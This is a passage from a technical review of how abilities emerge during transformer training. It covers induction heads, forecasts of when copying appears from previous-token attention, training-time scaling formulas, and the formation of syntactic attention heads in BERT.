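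With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that a lack of access to the previous token had held back the improvement. It is weaker evidence for the role of induction heads specifically, because smeared keys help any mechanism that needs to know which token came before. The experiment also covered only one-layer and two-layer models, so it can't rule out other causes in larger ones.

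Removing heads is a more targeted test. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads from the small models at many points in training, for a total of more than 50,000 removals. For each removal, they ran the intact model and stored all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head's attention fixed to its stored pattern. This isolates what the head contributes through its output, excluding any effect on where later heads attend.

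In the small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because those heads help with ordinary prediction, and removing them leaves more for context to contribute. In models with MLPs the evidence is only suggestive, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing them no longer simply add together.

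The full-scale models were not tested this way. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) has since removed eight previous-token heads from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the model's accuracy on a synthetic induction test fell from 4.05 per cent to zero. When randomly chosen heads were removed instead, accuracy was 4.40 per cent. The drop is consistent with the two-head account, but the model could barely do the task even with all its heads intact.

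Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the transition is the point at which a model learns to use the output of one layer in another. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that result from this change, and others that form at the same time could account for part of the gain. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such mechanisms.

### Performance before the transition

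Induction heads clearly differ from parity on the first of the four questions, whether performance was flat beforehand, because total loss was falling throughout. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) studied a small model. In the first stage of training, the model's predictions became close to those of a bigram table, which lists how often each token follows each other token. In the second, the model got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. This knowledge helps about as much at position 50 as at position 500, so it lowers the loss without raising the in-context learning score.

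The in-context score wasn't zero before the window either. It was less than 0.15 nats before and about 0.4 after, so up to about a third of the final gain could already have been there. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75 per cent of the gain formed within the window, which would put the earlier share below a quarter. Either way, most of the gain came in a short window about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through the large models' training, so it meets the definition of a transition. In the worked parity example, by contrast, the network had made less than half a per cent of its gain in accuracy halfway to the solution.

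The early gain probably comes from simpler uses of context. Reading more of a text narrows down its subject, and words that have already appeared are likely to appear again. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found a clear example in transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first treated all tokens as equally likely, then predicted from how often each token had occurred in the current sequence, and only later switched rapidly to the correct rule, which is a form of induction. A single head can do the intermediate step by attending broadly and raising the probability of the tokens it attends to. This explanation would also fit the small amount of in-context learning seen in one-layer models, but it is inferred from other models rather than from an analysis of the early gain in Olsson's.

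Repeated random sequences test copying more directly, because knowledge of language doesn't help with them. Accuracy on tests of pure copying seems to stay closer to flat before it rises. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), a model's accuracy at copying from its context stayed low until 10 billion tokens and rose sharply at 15 billion. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that the ability to complete a repeated string appeared suddenly in the models that acquired it.

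Even here, though, partial learning lowers the loss. Take a sequence of 25 different random tokens, repeated except for the last token, which the model has to predict. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. One that has learned only to favour tokens already in the sequence can spread its probability evenly over those 25, which gives a loss of ln 25, or 3.2 nats. It would still be right only 4 per cent of the time, so accuracy would look almost flat while the loss fell by more than two thirds. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which follows two Pythia models through training, measures copying by how much lower the loss is on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first. A measure of this kind would detect that partial progress. In parity, by contrast, identifying two of the three relevant bits leaves both accuracy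 and loss at chance.

The internal changes look more like those in sparse parity learning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* reports that the heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to shared parts of the model's internal state before its outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. Attention scores alone may give less warning. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which uses a toy copying task, every head's score was negligible at step 120, before the loss dropped. By step 200, while the loss was dropping, previous-token heads had appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second. One run per model isn't enough to show whether any of these signals can predict when the transition will come.

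### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Part of their case was that some of these heads do more than copy literally. In their model with 13 billion parameters, they found one head that also attended to the matching word in another language, and another that attended to earlier lines with the same abstract pattern. The second head put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions. These examples show that induction heads can contribute to more abstract tasks, but not how much they contribute.

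Later studies have mostly argued that induction heads play a smaller role, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson measured it as the fall in loss between two positions in ordinary text. The term more often refers to few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples ("Greece: Athens, China: Beijing") and the model must complete a new one ("Egypt").

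In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a capital city. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

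Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore remove heads that also contribute to function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that weren't also strong induction heads still did considerable damage. Olsson's loss-based score, however, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

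Some evidence suggests that induction heads play a larger role. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters and found that removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads. They also cite Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, who found that removing a small share of induction heads cut few-shot gains on abstract patterns by up to about 32 per cent. Yin and Steinhardt attribute Crosbie and Shutova's effect to heads that do both jobs. That is plausible, but an experiment that leaves all such heads in place could also underestimate what induction contributes.

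Sabry and Belz also tried to strengthen induction directly by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training data. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks. A high induction score therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the model relies on the head.

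Copying may involve more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found separate heads in Llama-2-7B for copying the next token and for copying a whole word or concept. When the next word consisted of several tokens, the token-copying heads attended to the next token, while the word-copying heads attended to the end of the word.

Şahin and colleagues tested whether a model needs induction heads to learn its other skills by discouraging copying during training. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss whenever that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the text. The second "urs" in the "Dursley" example would not count. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss. They trained two one-billion-parameter models, one with HAPAX and one without, for 19,900 steps.

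| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 80% | 12 | 1 |
| Final accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that copying alone can't solve | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5 per cent on the copying test, so HAPAX's effect on copying depended on which tokens were left out. The sudden rise in prefix-matching scores disappeared under HAPAX, but the other few-shot skills appeared at about the same point in training in both models.

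Şahin and colleagues also recalculated Olsson's score using only tokens that copying couldn't predict. The sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinarily trained model. The jump therefore seems to reflect copying, which supports the link between induction heads and Olsson's measurements but weakens the claim that the same event marks the start of in-context learning in general.

HAPAX removes the reward for correct copying, but it still penalises incorrect copying, because a token that breaks an earlier pattern, like "Potter" after "Mrs", counts towards the loss. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model suppressed the token they attended to. The main comparison also uses only one seed, and both models had low accuracy on some of the tasks.

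Induction heads might help function-vector heads form. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. The HAPAX model developed function-vector heads without the abrupt transition, so they probably don't depend on the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. But HAPAX did not remove induction completely, so a few weak induction heads might still have helped.

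## What forms before an induction head, and how far it predicts the timing

An induction head can find the right token only if an earlier layer has recorded, at each position, which token came before. If the previous-token head that makes this record forms well before the induction head, it could be an early sign that copying is about to appear. Howe tests this in an unreviewed preprint, first on public checkpoints and then on 118 small models trained for the purpose.

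### The order in public checkpoints

Howe tracked three quantities through five Pythia runs, with models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters: the highest previous-token score among heads in the early layers, the highest prefix-matching score of any head, and the copying gain, which is how much repetition lowers the loss on random tokens.

At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the prefix-matching score was only 0.019 and the copying gain only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the prefix-matching score had risen to 0.93 and the copying gain to 9.7 nats. The maximum copying gain is 10.8 nats, the loss from giving every token equal probability.

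Pythia has no checkpoints between these two, at steps 512 and 1,000, so they establish the order of events but we can't tell much from them about the warning time. Howe also compared the previous-token score with a training-loss threshold chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible. The previous-token score gave the earlier alarm in four of the five runs, by one to eight checkpoints. Pythia's early checkpoints are close together, so a lead of several checkpoints may not be many steps.

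OLMo and OLMo-2, two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, show the same order, though they differ from Pythia in architecture, data and tokeniser. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copying gain of 0.71 nats, and its copying gain had passed Howe's threshold of 2 nats by 12 billion. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copying gain (−0.14 nats). It had passed the threshold by 21 billion, but the change could have happened at any point in the 20 billion tokens between those two measurements.

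It is useful to know that these parts form in the same order across model families, but that can't show that a run whose previous-token head forms earlier will also learn to copy earlier. Copying improved suddenly at the same checkpoint in all five Pythia runs, so there was no difference in timing to predict.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it, except that passages repeat within the context. The distance between repeats varies so that the models can't copy by looking back a fixed number of positions, as they could in an earlier design.

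The alarm was the first test at which a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. A model counted as able to copy once its copying gain was at least 2 nats at two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of the time the skill took to appear. The rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and the timing of the skill was 0.977 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995).

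A well-chosen threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late, so it detected the drop while it was happening. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake. The slight rise in copying gain before the main jump did not help predict the timing, with a rank correlation of −0.03.

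Someone who knew only the range of steps at which the induction head formed could guess step 6,525 for every run and never be wrong by more than 875 steps. The forecast is much more precise. Howe used 15 of the seeds to set an interval around it, and that interval, only 300 steps wide, covered all 15 of the others. But the forecast comes when about 85 per cent of the wait is over. Most of the difference between fast and slow seeds has built up by then, in the time the previous-token head takes to form, and the forecast doesn't explain that difference. Unlike the restarted parity runs, Howe's runs don't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the batches.

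Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten saw the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form anyway, but the current token is enough to predict the next one in this language, so looking one position further back helps only when something repeats.

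### Blind tests of the forecast

Howe next fixed in advance the rule that copying should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The timestamped record of this is in Howe's own public code repository, not an independent registry. In ten new runs with a wider model and less repetition, copying appeared within that interval every time. With a new artificial language of the same kind, it did so in nine of ten runs. The alarm did not go off in any of six further runs that could not learn induction.

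The fixed interval held because neither change altered the overall pace of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and skill grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size increased it by a factor of 2.35. The gap was steadier as a proportion of the time to the skill. Over 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came at a median of 84 per cent of that time, with a range from 74 to 90 per cent. This led to a new rule that copying appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and five more runs at an untried learning rate all fit it.

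The proportional rule is much looser than the fixed one. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, nearly as wide as the spread among the original 30 seeds. Passing such a loose test is weak evidence for the rule, though the five observed multiples were close together, at 1.16 to 1.23. Howe has no established explanation for why the proportion should be about 84 per cent.

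The first half of Howe's paper, on 466 runs that showed grokking, gives reasons for caution about any such signal. The overall size of the weights predicted the transition well in ordinary runs, but its median warning time fell to zero in runs where an intervention held that size fixed. A different measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but new runs showed that it mostly reflected whether Howe had intervened in a run.

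### A language that sets off false alarms

The alarm avoided false positives because previous-token attention had no use except in induction. To remove this condition, Howe designed a "trap" language, in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one. In this language, previous-token attention improves prediction even if nothing repeats.

The alarm went off in all ten runs on this language that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed, but no induction head followed. Howe had predicted this failure and specified a remedy beforehand, which was to raise the alarm only if the previous-token score and a slight copying gain appeared at the same test. The copying gain alone was also unreliable, giving a brief false alarm in two of the ten runs that did learn induction. Together, the two signals produced no false alarms in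 either language and ranked the ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Real text is closer to the trap language. The word after "in the" is often different from the word after "on the", so a model predicts better if it knows the previous token as well as the current one. A previous-token head in a language model could therefore have formed for reasons unrelated to copying, which makes the combined alarm the more relevant result. Howe developed it on two-layer models and a single skill, and says that most skills have no known precursor to monitor.

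### Batch size, context size and repetition

Within one set of training settings, seeds changed the date of copying by up to 31 per cent in Howe's original runs. The settings themselves matter far more. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider trained GPT-2 models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size and the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence). They added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and dated each transition by fitting three straight lines to the best prefix-matching score. The date is where the flat first line ends, so it marks the start of the rise. Across 35 models they obtained

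$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where U is the number of updates before the rise, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the context size.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent, but each update covers twice as much text, so the model needs about 55 per cent more tokens. Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by about 35 per cent and raises the number of tokens by about 30 per cent. A change can therefore look earlier when plotted against updates and later when plotted against tokens. The number of parameters made no detectable difference.

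Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which are known in advance, so the predicted and observed values share a large factor. In a stricter test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula accounted for between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

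The error can still matter for an individual model. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that the rise starts at about step 410, but Howe found the prefix-matching score still close to zero at step 512. Aoyama and colleagues had also judged that OLMo's first public checkpoint probably came too late to capture the rise, yet Howe found that OLMo's copying was still incomplete at 8 billion tokens. One likely reason is that the formula leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2 runs. Howe found that halving the learning rate delays copying.

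The formula also has no term for seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of batch and context size with three seeds each, and the standard deviation in the number of updates was between about 2 and 16 per cent. The average number of updates, by contrast, ranged from about 800 to 20,000 across the six combinations. So the settings largely determine when induction heads form, and the seed makes a modest adjustment. (Whether that holds for single tasks in Pythia is the subject of a later section.)

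Induction heads also need text in which copying helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before (A by B and E by F), so the reliability is 0.5.

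They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of the two. Whether induction heads formed depended more than twice as strongly on reliability as on frequency, and the fitted boundary between success and failure was

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The boundary is at a reliability of about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1 and about 0.16 when the frequency is 0.9. No model formed induction heads when the reliability was 0.1, however often tokens recurred.

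The boundary doesn't carry over to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07. These values are well inside the region where the boundary predicts no induction heads, but models trained on such sequences formed them anyway. The averages probably hide some highly reliable repetitions. A surname split into several tokens almost always repeats in the same order, while "the" is followed by something new nearly every time. The artificial text had the same repetition rate for every token, so it had no such highly reliable cases.

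### Why a longer context can delay induction

When Aoyama and colleagues selected real text so that more sequences contained a repeated pair, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply but started rising at about the same time. More repetition went with a slightly earlier start, as expected, but the correlation (−0.64) was not statistically significant with so few models. When only 30 per cent of sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

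Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a clear effect of repetition on timing and derived a reason for it. Their simplest model receives L random vectors with d components each, and the right answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. It has to learn both where to look and which function to apply. At the start it attends equally to every position, so the relevant vector gets only 1/L of the attention. Let w be how much of the function the model has learned, and a how far the right position's attention score exceeds the others. Close to the start, these follow

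$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+a}{L\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\frac{w}{L\sqrt d}$$

With w at zero, nothing pushes attention towards the right position. The function has to improve a little first, using the faint signal that even attention lets through. Better attention then strengthens that signal, and a better function gives attention more reason to focus, so the two accelerate together. The time needed to remove a share ε of the loss is

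$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{L\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\big(\varepsilon L\sqrt d\big)$$

With 64 components and ε at 0.8, increasing the sequence length L from 512 to 1,024 positions makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long. Repeating the relevant vector in the sequence has the same effect as dividing L by the number of times the vector appears, because attention spread evenly across positions then puts more total weight on it.

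Copying requires two attention layers to focus, and the time needed to learn it grows more steeply with length. Zucchet and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a recall task, in which the model sees a list of key–value pairs, then one of the keys, and must give its value. The time to reach 5 per cent accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the list made learning take about 4.8 times as long. Both layers learned their attention patterns together in a single transition. Zucchet and colleagues hypothesize that the exponent is high because the two patterns depend on each other.

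Repeating the relevant pair within the context made the skill appear in as little as a quarter of the time. Using two particular keys more often than the rest across the whole training set made it appear in as little as half the time. Zucchet and colleagues measured both effects on test lists without repetition. Too much repetition taught the model to give the most common value in the list, a rule that fails when nothing repeats.

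A longer context delays induction in the recall task but reduces the number of updates it requires in real text. These results are compatible because a longer context has several effects. It gives the model more positions to search for the right one, and the recall task isolates this effect. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, a longer context also put more text into each update and raised the number of repeated pairs. Some of their runs with very long contexts suggest that the transition may start to come later again once these benefits level off, but Aoyama and colleagues describe this explanation as only plausible.

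A proof exists for a simplified version of the recall task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a two-layer model that sees N items with their labels and must give the label of one item. They assume that all weights start at zero and follow the exact average gradient, with items, labels and positions drawn so that no direction is special. The weights can then change in only 19 ways, whatever the size of the model. In experiments, just three of these grew large:

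- α makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching item.
- γ passes the label found in this way to the output.

When only these three were free to change during training, the loss followed almost the same curve but fell slightly faster. For this restricted model, and under some further assumptions about the inputs, Muşat and colleagues prove that the time until all three are in place grows in proportion to N². Doubling the length of the list therefore makes that time about four times as long, which is not far from the factor of 4.8 in the less idealised experiments.

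Surprisingly, γ grows first, β second, and previous-token attention (α) last, the reverse of what Howe found. γ can start immediately because attention spread evenly over the list returns a blend of everything in it, including the right label, and passing on this blend is better than giving no answer. β can start next because the untrained first layer also attends evenly, which leaves a faint trace of each item at its own label. Sharpening the first layer's attention brings a large benefit only after the second layer learns to use that trace, and α then grows quickly.

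### Several parts that multiply

An earlier paper, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), examined the parts of the circuit during training. Its two-layer models saw two pictures of handwritten characters, each with a label, and then had to label a third picture of one of the same two characters. The labels changed from example to example, so the models couldn't memorise them. At first the models learned only to choose between the two labels shown, which gave 50 per cent accuracy instead of the 20 per cent expected from guessing among all five. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

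Singh and colleagues then trained new models while supplying a correct, complete version of part of the computation from the first training step, a method they call clamping. If the lack of that part had been delaying the other parts, the abrupt transition should change or disappear.

| Part supplied from the start | Remaining loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
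| Previous-token attention only | Similar plateau and transition |
| All of the first layer's work | Transition lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label | Smooth, with no plateau |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer's work and copying | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's computation, matching the final picture to the right label, and copying that label to the output. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, and copying took longer when it had more labels.

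The second row of the table limits what we can conclude from a previous-token score. Supplying perfect previous-token attention hardly changed the timing of the transition, whereas the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues built into their models made it happen earlier. This is probably because smeared keys also deliver the previous token's information in a form that the induction head can use immediately. In an ordinary model, the first layer has to learn to write that information, and a later head has to learn to read it. Howe's alarm measures only attention, so it can predict the timing well even if learning that attention was not the step that delayed copying.

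Why three interacting parts produce a plateau is easiest to see with three numbers. Singh and colleagues use three vectors whose product must match a target. If each vector is a single number with a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc)$$

with similar equations for b and c. Suppose every number that still has to be learned starts at 0.01, and the others are fixed at 1.

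| Numbers still to learn | Growth rate of each, w | Time to go from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | w²(1 − w³) | 98 |
| Two | w(1 − w²) | 4.1 |
| One | 1 − w | 0.7 |

With three numbers, w grows at a rate of almost exactly w² while it is small. The relevant weights in the worked parity example followed the same equation, so induction, like parity, has a plateau because its parts are multiplied together. If one part is already in place, the plateau is far shorter, but it doesn't disappear until only one part is left to learn.

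### Parts that earn a reward of their own

Singh and colleagues assume that neither a previous-token head nor an induction head reduces the loss without the other. That is reasonable for their task, where the loss depends only on the final label. In ordinary language modelling, the loss includes the prediction at every position, so a previous-token head can be useful long before an induction head forms. For example, the early gains on three- and four-token sequences in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* require information about earlier tokens.

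This suggests a difference from parity. A learner that has found two of three relevant bits still predicts no better than chance, while half of the induction circuit may already lower a language model's loss. If so, gradient descent could build the previous-token head because it is useful by itself, and the model would start learning to copy with one part of the circuit already finished. This is an inference, because none of these studies shows why the previous-token heads in Pythia or OLMo formed.

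Howe's two artificial languages allow a partial test of this inference. In the trap language, previous-token attention is useful apart from induction, and the previous-token head formed even in models that could never learn induction. So part of the circuit can form on a separate reward, as the inference requires. In the simple language, the head didn't form without repetition, which means copying was its only source of reward.

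But in the simple language, where previous-token attention had no separate reward, the head still formed about 975 steps before copying, so forming first doesn't prove that a previous-token head was rewarded separately. Part of the lead may come from the thresholds, since a previous-token score of 0.10 is a low threshold and a copying gain of 2 nats is a fairly high one. Part may come from the same multiplicative delay as in parity. The result also differs from Muşat and colleagues' idealised task, where previous-token attention had no separate reward either but grew last. The order therefore also seems to depend on what the rest of the model can do with a weak first-layer signal.

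Rewarding one part of a circuit separately doesn't guarantee that the whole circuit forms sooner. Howe abandoned one version of the trap language because it contained so much other structure to learn that induction didn't appear within the training budget. Howe tentatively suggests that the things a model has to learn compete for the same updates. The three-number example leaves out this competition, so its drop from 98 to 4.1 only indicates what happens when learning one part takes no updates away from the rest.

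The separate reward makes forecasting harder. In the simple language, the previous-token head grew only because copying was developing, so it predicted copying very well. In the trap language, the head was useful on its own, and its growth predicted nothing until Howe combined it with a sign of copying itself. Parity is at the opposite extreme from the trap language, because movement in the relevant weights contributes only to the final answer.

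Where ordinary text falls on the scale is unknown, but training models on text without repeated pairs could settle it. If the models still form previous-token heads, those heads are useful for something other than induction. Aoyama and colleagues already have a way to select such text in sequences of 64 tokens, but they measured induction heads and copying, not previous-token heads.

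## Syntactic attention in BERT

A previous-token head always attends one position back. Attending to grammar is harder, because a verb's subject or object can be any number of words away. Within a short stretch of training, BERT develops heads that attend to these words. Chen and colleagues found that the model's scores on a grammar test start to climb soon afterwards. They also encouraged and suppressed these heads during training to test whether the heads cause the skill.

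### Measuring grammar inside and outside the model

In dependency grammar, every word in a sentence except one has a single parent, another word that it modifies or completes. The word without a parent is usually the main verb, such as "sold" in "The old painter sold two portraits".

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | painter | determiner |
| old | painter | adjective |
| painter | sold | subject |
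| two | portraits | number |
| portraits | sold | object |

BERT's ordinary training doesn't include these labels, but a head can still learn to attend strongly along one kind of link, such as that between a verb and its object. This helps the model predict a hidden word from the words linked to it. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation Syntactic Attention Structure (SAS). Other researchers had described it in fully trained models in 2019, but they had not described when it forms.

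The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) measures SAS by using each head to guess parents. Write α_ij for the attention weight from word i to word j. The head's guess for the parent of word i is

$$\hat p(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\;\max(\alpha_{ij},\,\alpha_{ji})$$

which is the word with the strongest attention link to word i in either direction. Suppose a head has a weight of 0.6 from "sold" to "portraits" and only 0.15 from "portraits" to "sold". If "portraits" has no stronger link with any other word, the guess for its parent is "sold", which is correct. For each relation, Chen and colleagues keep whichever of BERT's 144 heads guesses best. The UAS is the share of words whose parent these chosen heads find, in 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents.

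The score somewhat overstates how well the heads track syntax. The known relation between a word and its parent determines which head makes the guess, so the heads don't have to identify the relation. Some guesses can also be correct without any use of grammar. In the example, "old", "painter" and "two" are all next to their parents, so a head that just attends to neighbouring words could get them right.

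BLiMP tests grammar through the model's output instead. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT doesn't directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, so Chen and colleagues hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens:

$$\text{PLL}(x)=\sum_i \ln P(x_i\mid \text{all the other tokens})$$

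The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Attention changes before the grammar scores

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base from scratch with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, after 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens of training. (The paper gives about 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps, but at 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, the total is 13 billion.) Since BERT predicts only the hidden 15 per cent of tokens, it had made about 0.4 billion predictions when the drop began.

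UAS jumped from roughly 0.1 to roughly 0.4 at the start of the drop in loss, then levelled off. Chen and colleagues call this jump the *structure onset*. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay by co-author Naomi Saphra, puts it at about step 20,000. The *capabilities onset*, when BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, came once UAS had peaked but while the loss was still falling steeply, so it followed within 10,000 steps. Accuracy rose from between 50 and 60 per cent to 74 per cent by step 100,000.

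The loss had already fallen once before this drop, early in training, and then levelled off. It started at about 10 nats, close to the 10.3 nats of a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The early fall probably came from learning which tokens are common, since that is the easiest way to improve on an even guess. The loss curve therefore has two drops, unlike the curve for parity, which stays at chance until the transition.

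UAS was more stable after the jump in some seeds than in others, but SAS formed almost entirely within a brief window in all three, which meets the definition of a transition. The drop in the loss lasted about 3 per cent of the 300,000 steps analysed.

MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 repeated BERT runs, is consistent with this. Five of the runs have intermediate checkpoints, and in those five, UAS rose and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. The BLiMP gain appears to fall in the same interval, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first or how abrupt either was.

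Even in the retrained models, "structure first, capabilities second" is true of BLiMP but not of every skill. Chen and colleagues also trained each checkpoint further on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and performance on most of them improved abruptly at the structure onset. On some BLiMP tasks, accuracy fell at the structure onset before rising later. The drop doesn't show in the average BLiMP curve, so the gap between the two onsets isn't a fixed delay for all of grammar.

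### Encouraging and suppressing the heads

The order of events doesn't show that SAS causes the gain in grammar, since both could result from some other change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma_{ij},\qquad \gamma_{ij}=\max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}+\max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

L_MLM is the ordinary loss on hidden tokens, the sum covers every word and its parent, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalizes the model when any head attends strongly between a word and its parent, while a negative λ rewards it.

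For suppression, λ was 0.001. If the highest weights that any head gave to the link between "sold" and "portraits" were 0.6 and 0.15, the penalty for that pair would be only 0.001 × (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.00075. But a sequence of 512 tokens contains hundreds of such pairs, and 400 pairs with this penalty would add 0.3 nats, which is enough to influence training. An automatic parser produced the parent labels for the Wikipedia part of the training text.

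Chen and colleagues report these averages over three seeds:

| Treatment of SAS | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

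Permanent suppression prevented the jump in UAS and lowered BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000 from 0.74 to 0.67. The loss also rose, from 1.77 to 2.02, so this result alone could just mean that the penalty made BERT a worse model in general.

Comparing models with equal loss gives a better test. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had a loss of 1.76 on predicting hidden words and a GLUE score of 0.73, almost the same as ordinary BERT at 100,000 steps. But its accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammar, was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for ordinary BERT. The standard error on the 0.62 is 0.05, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

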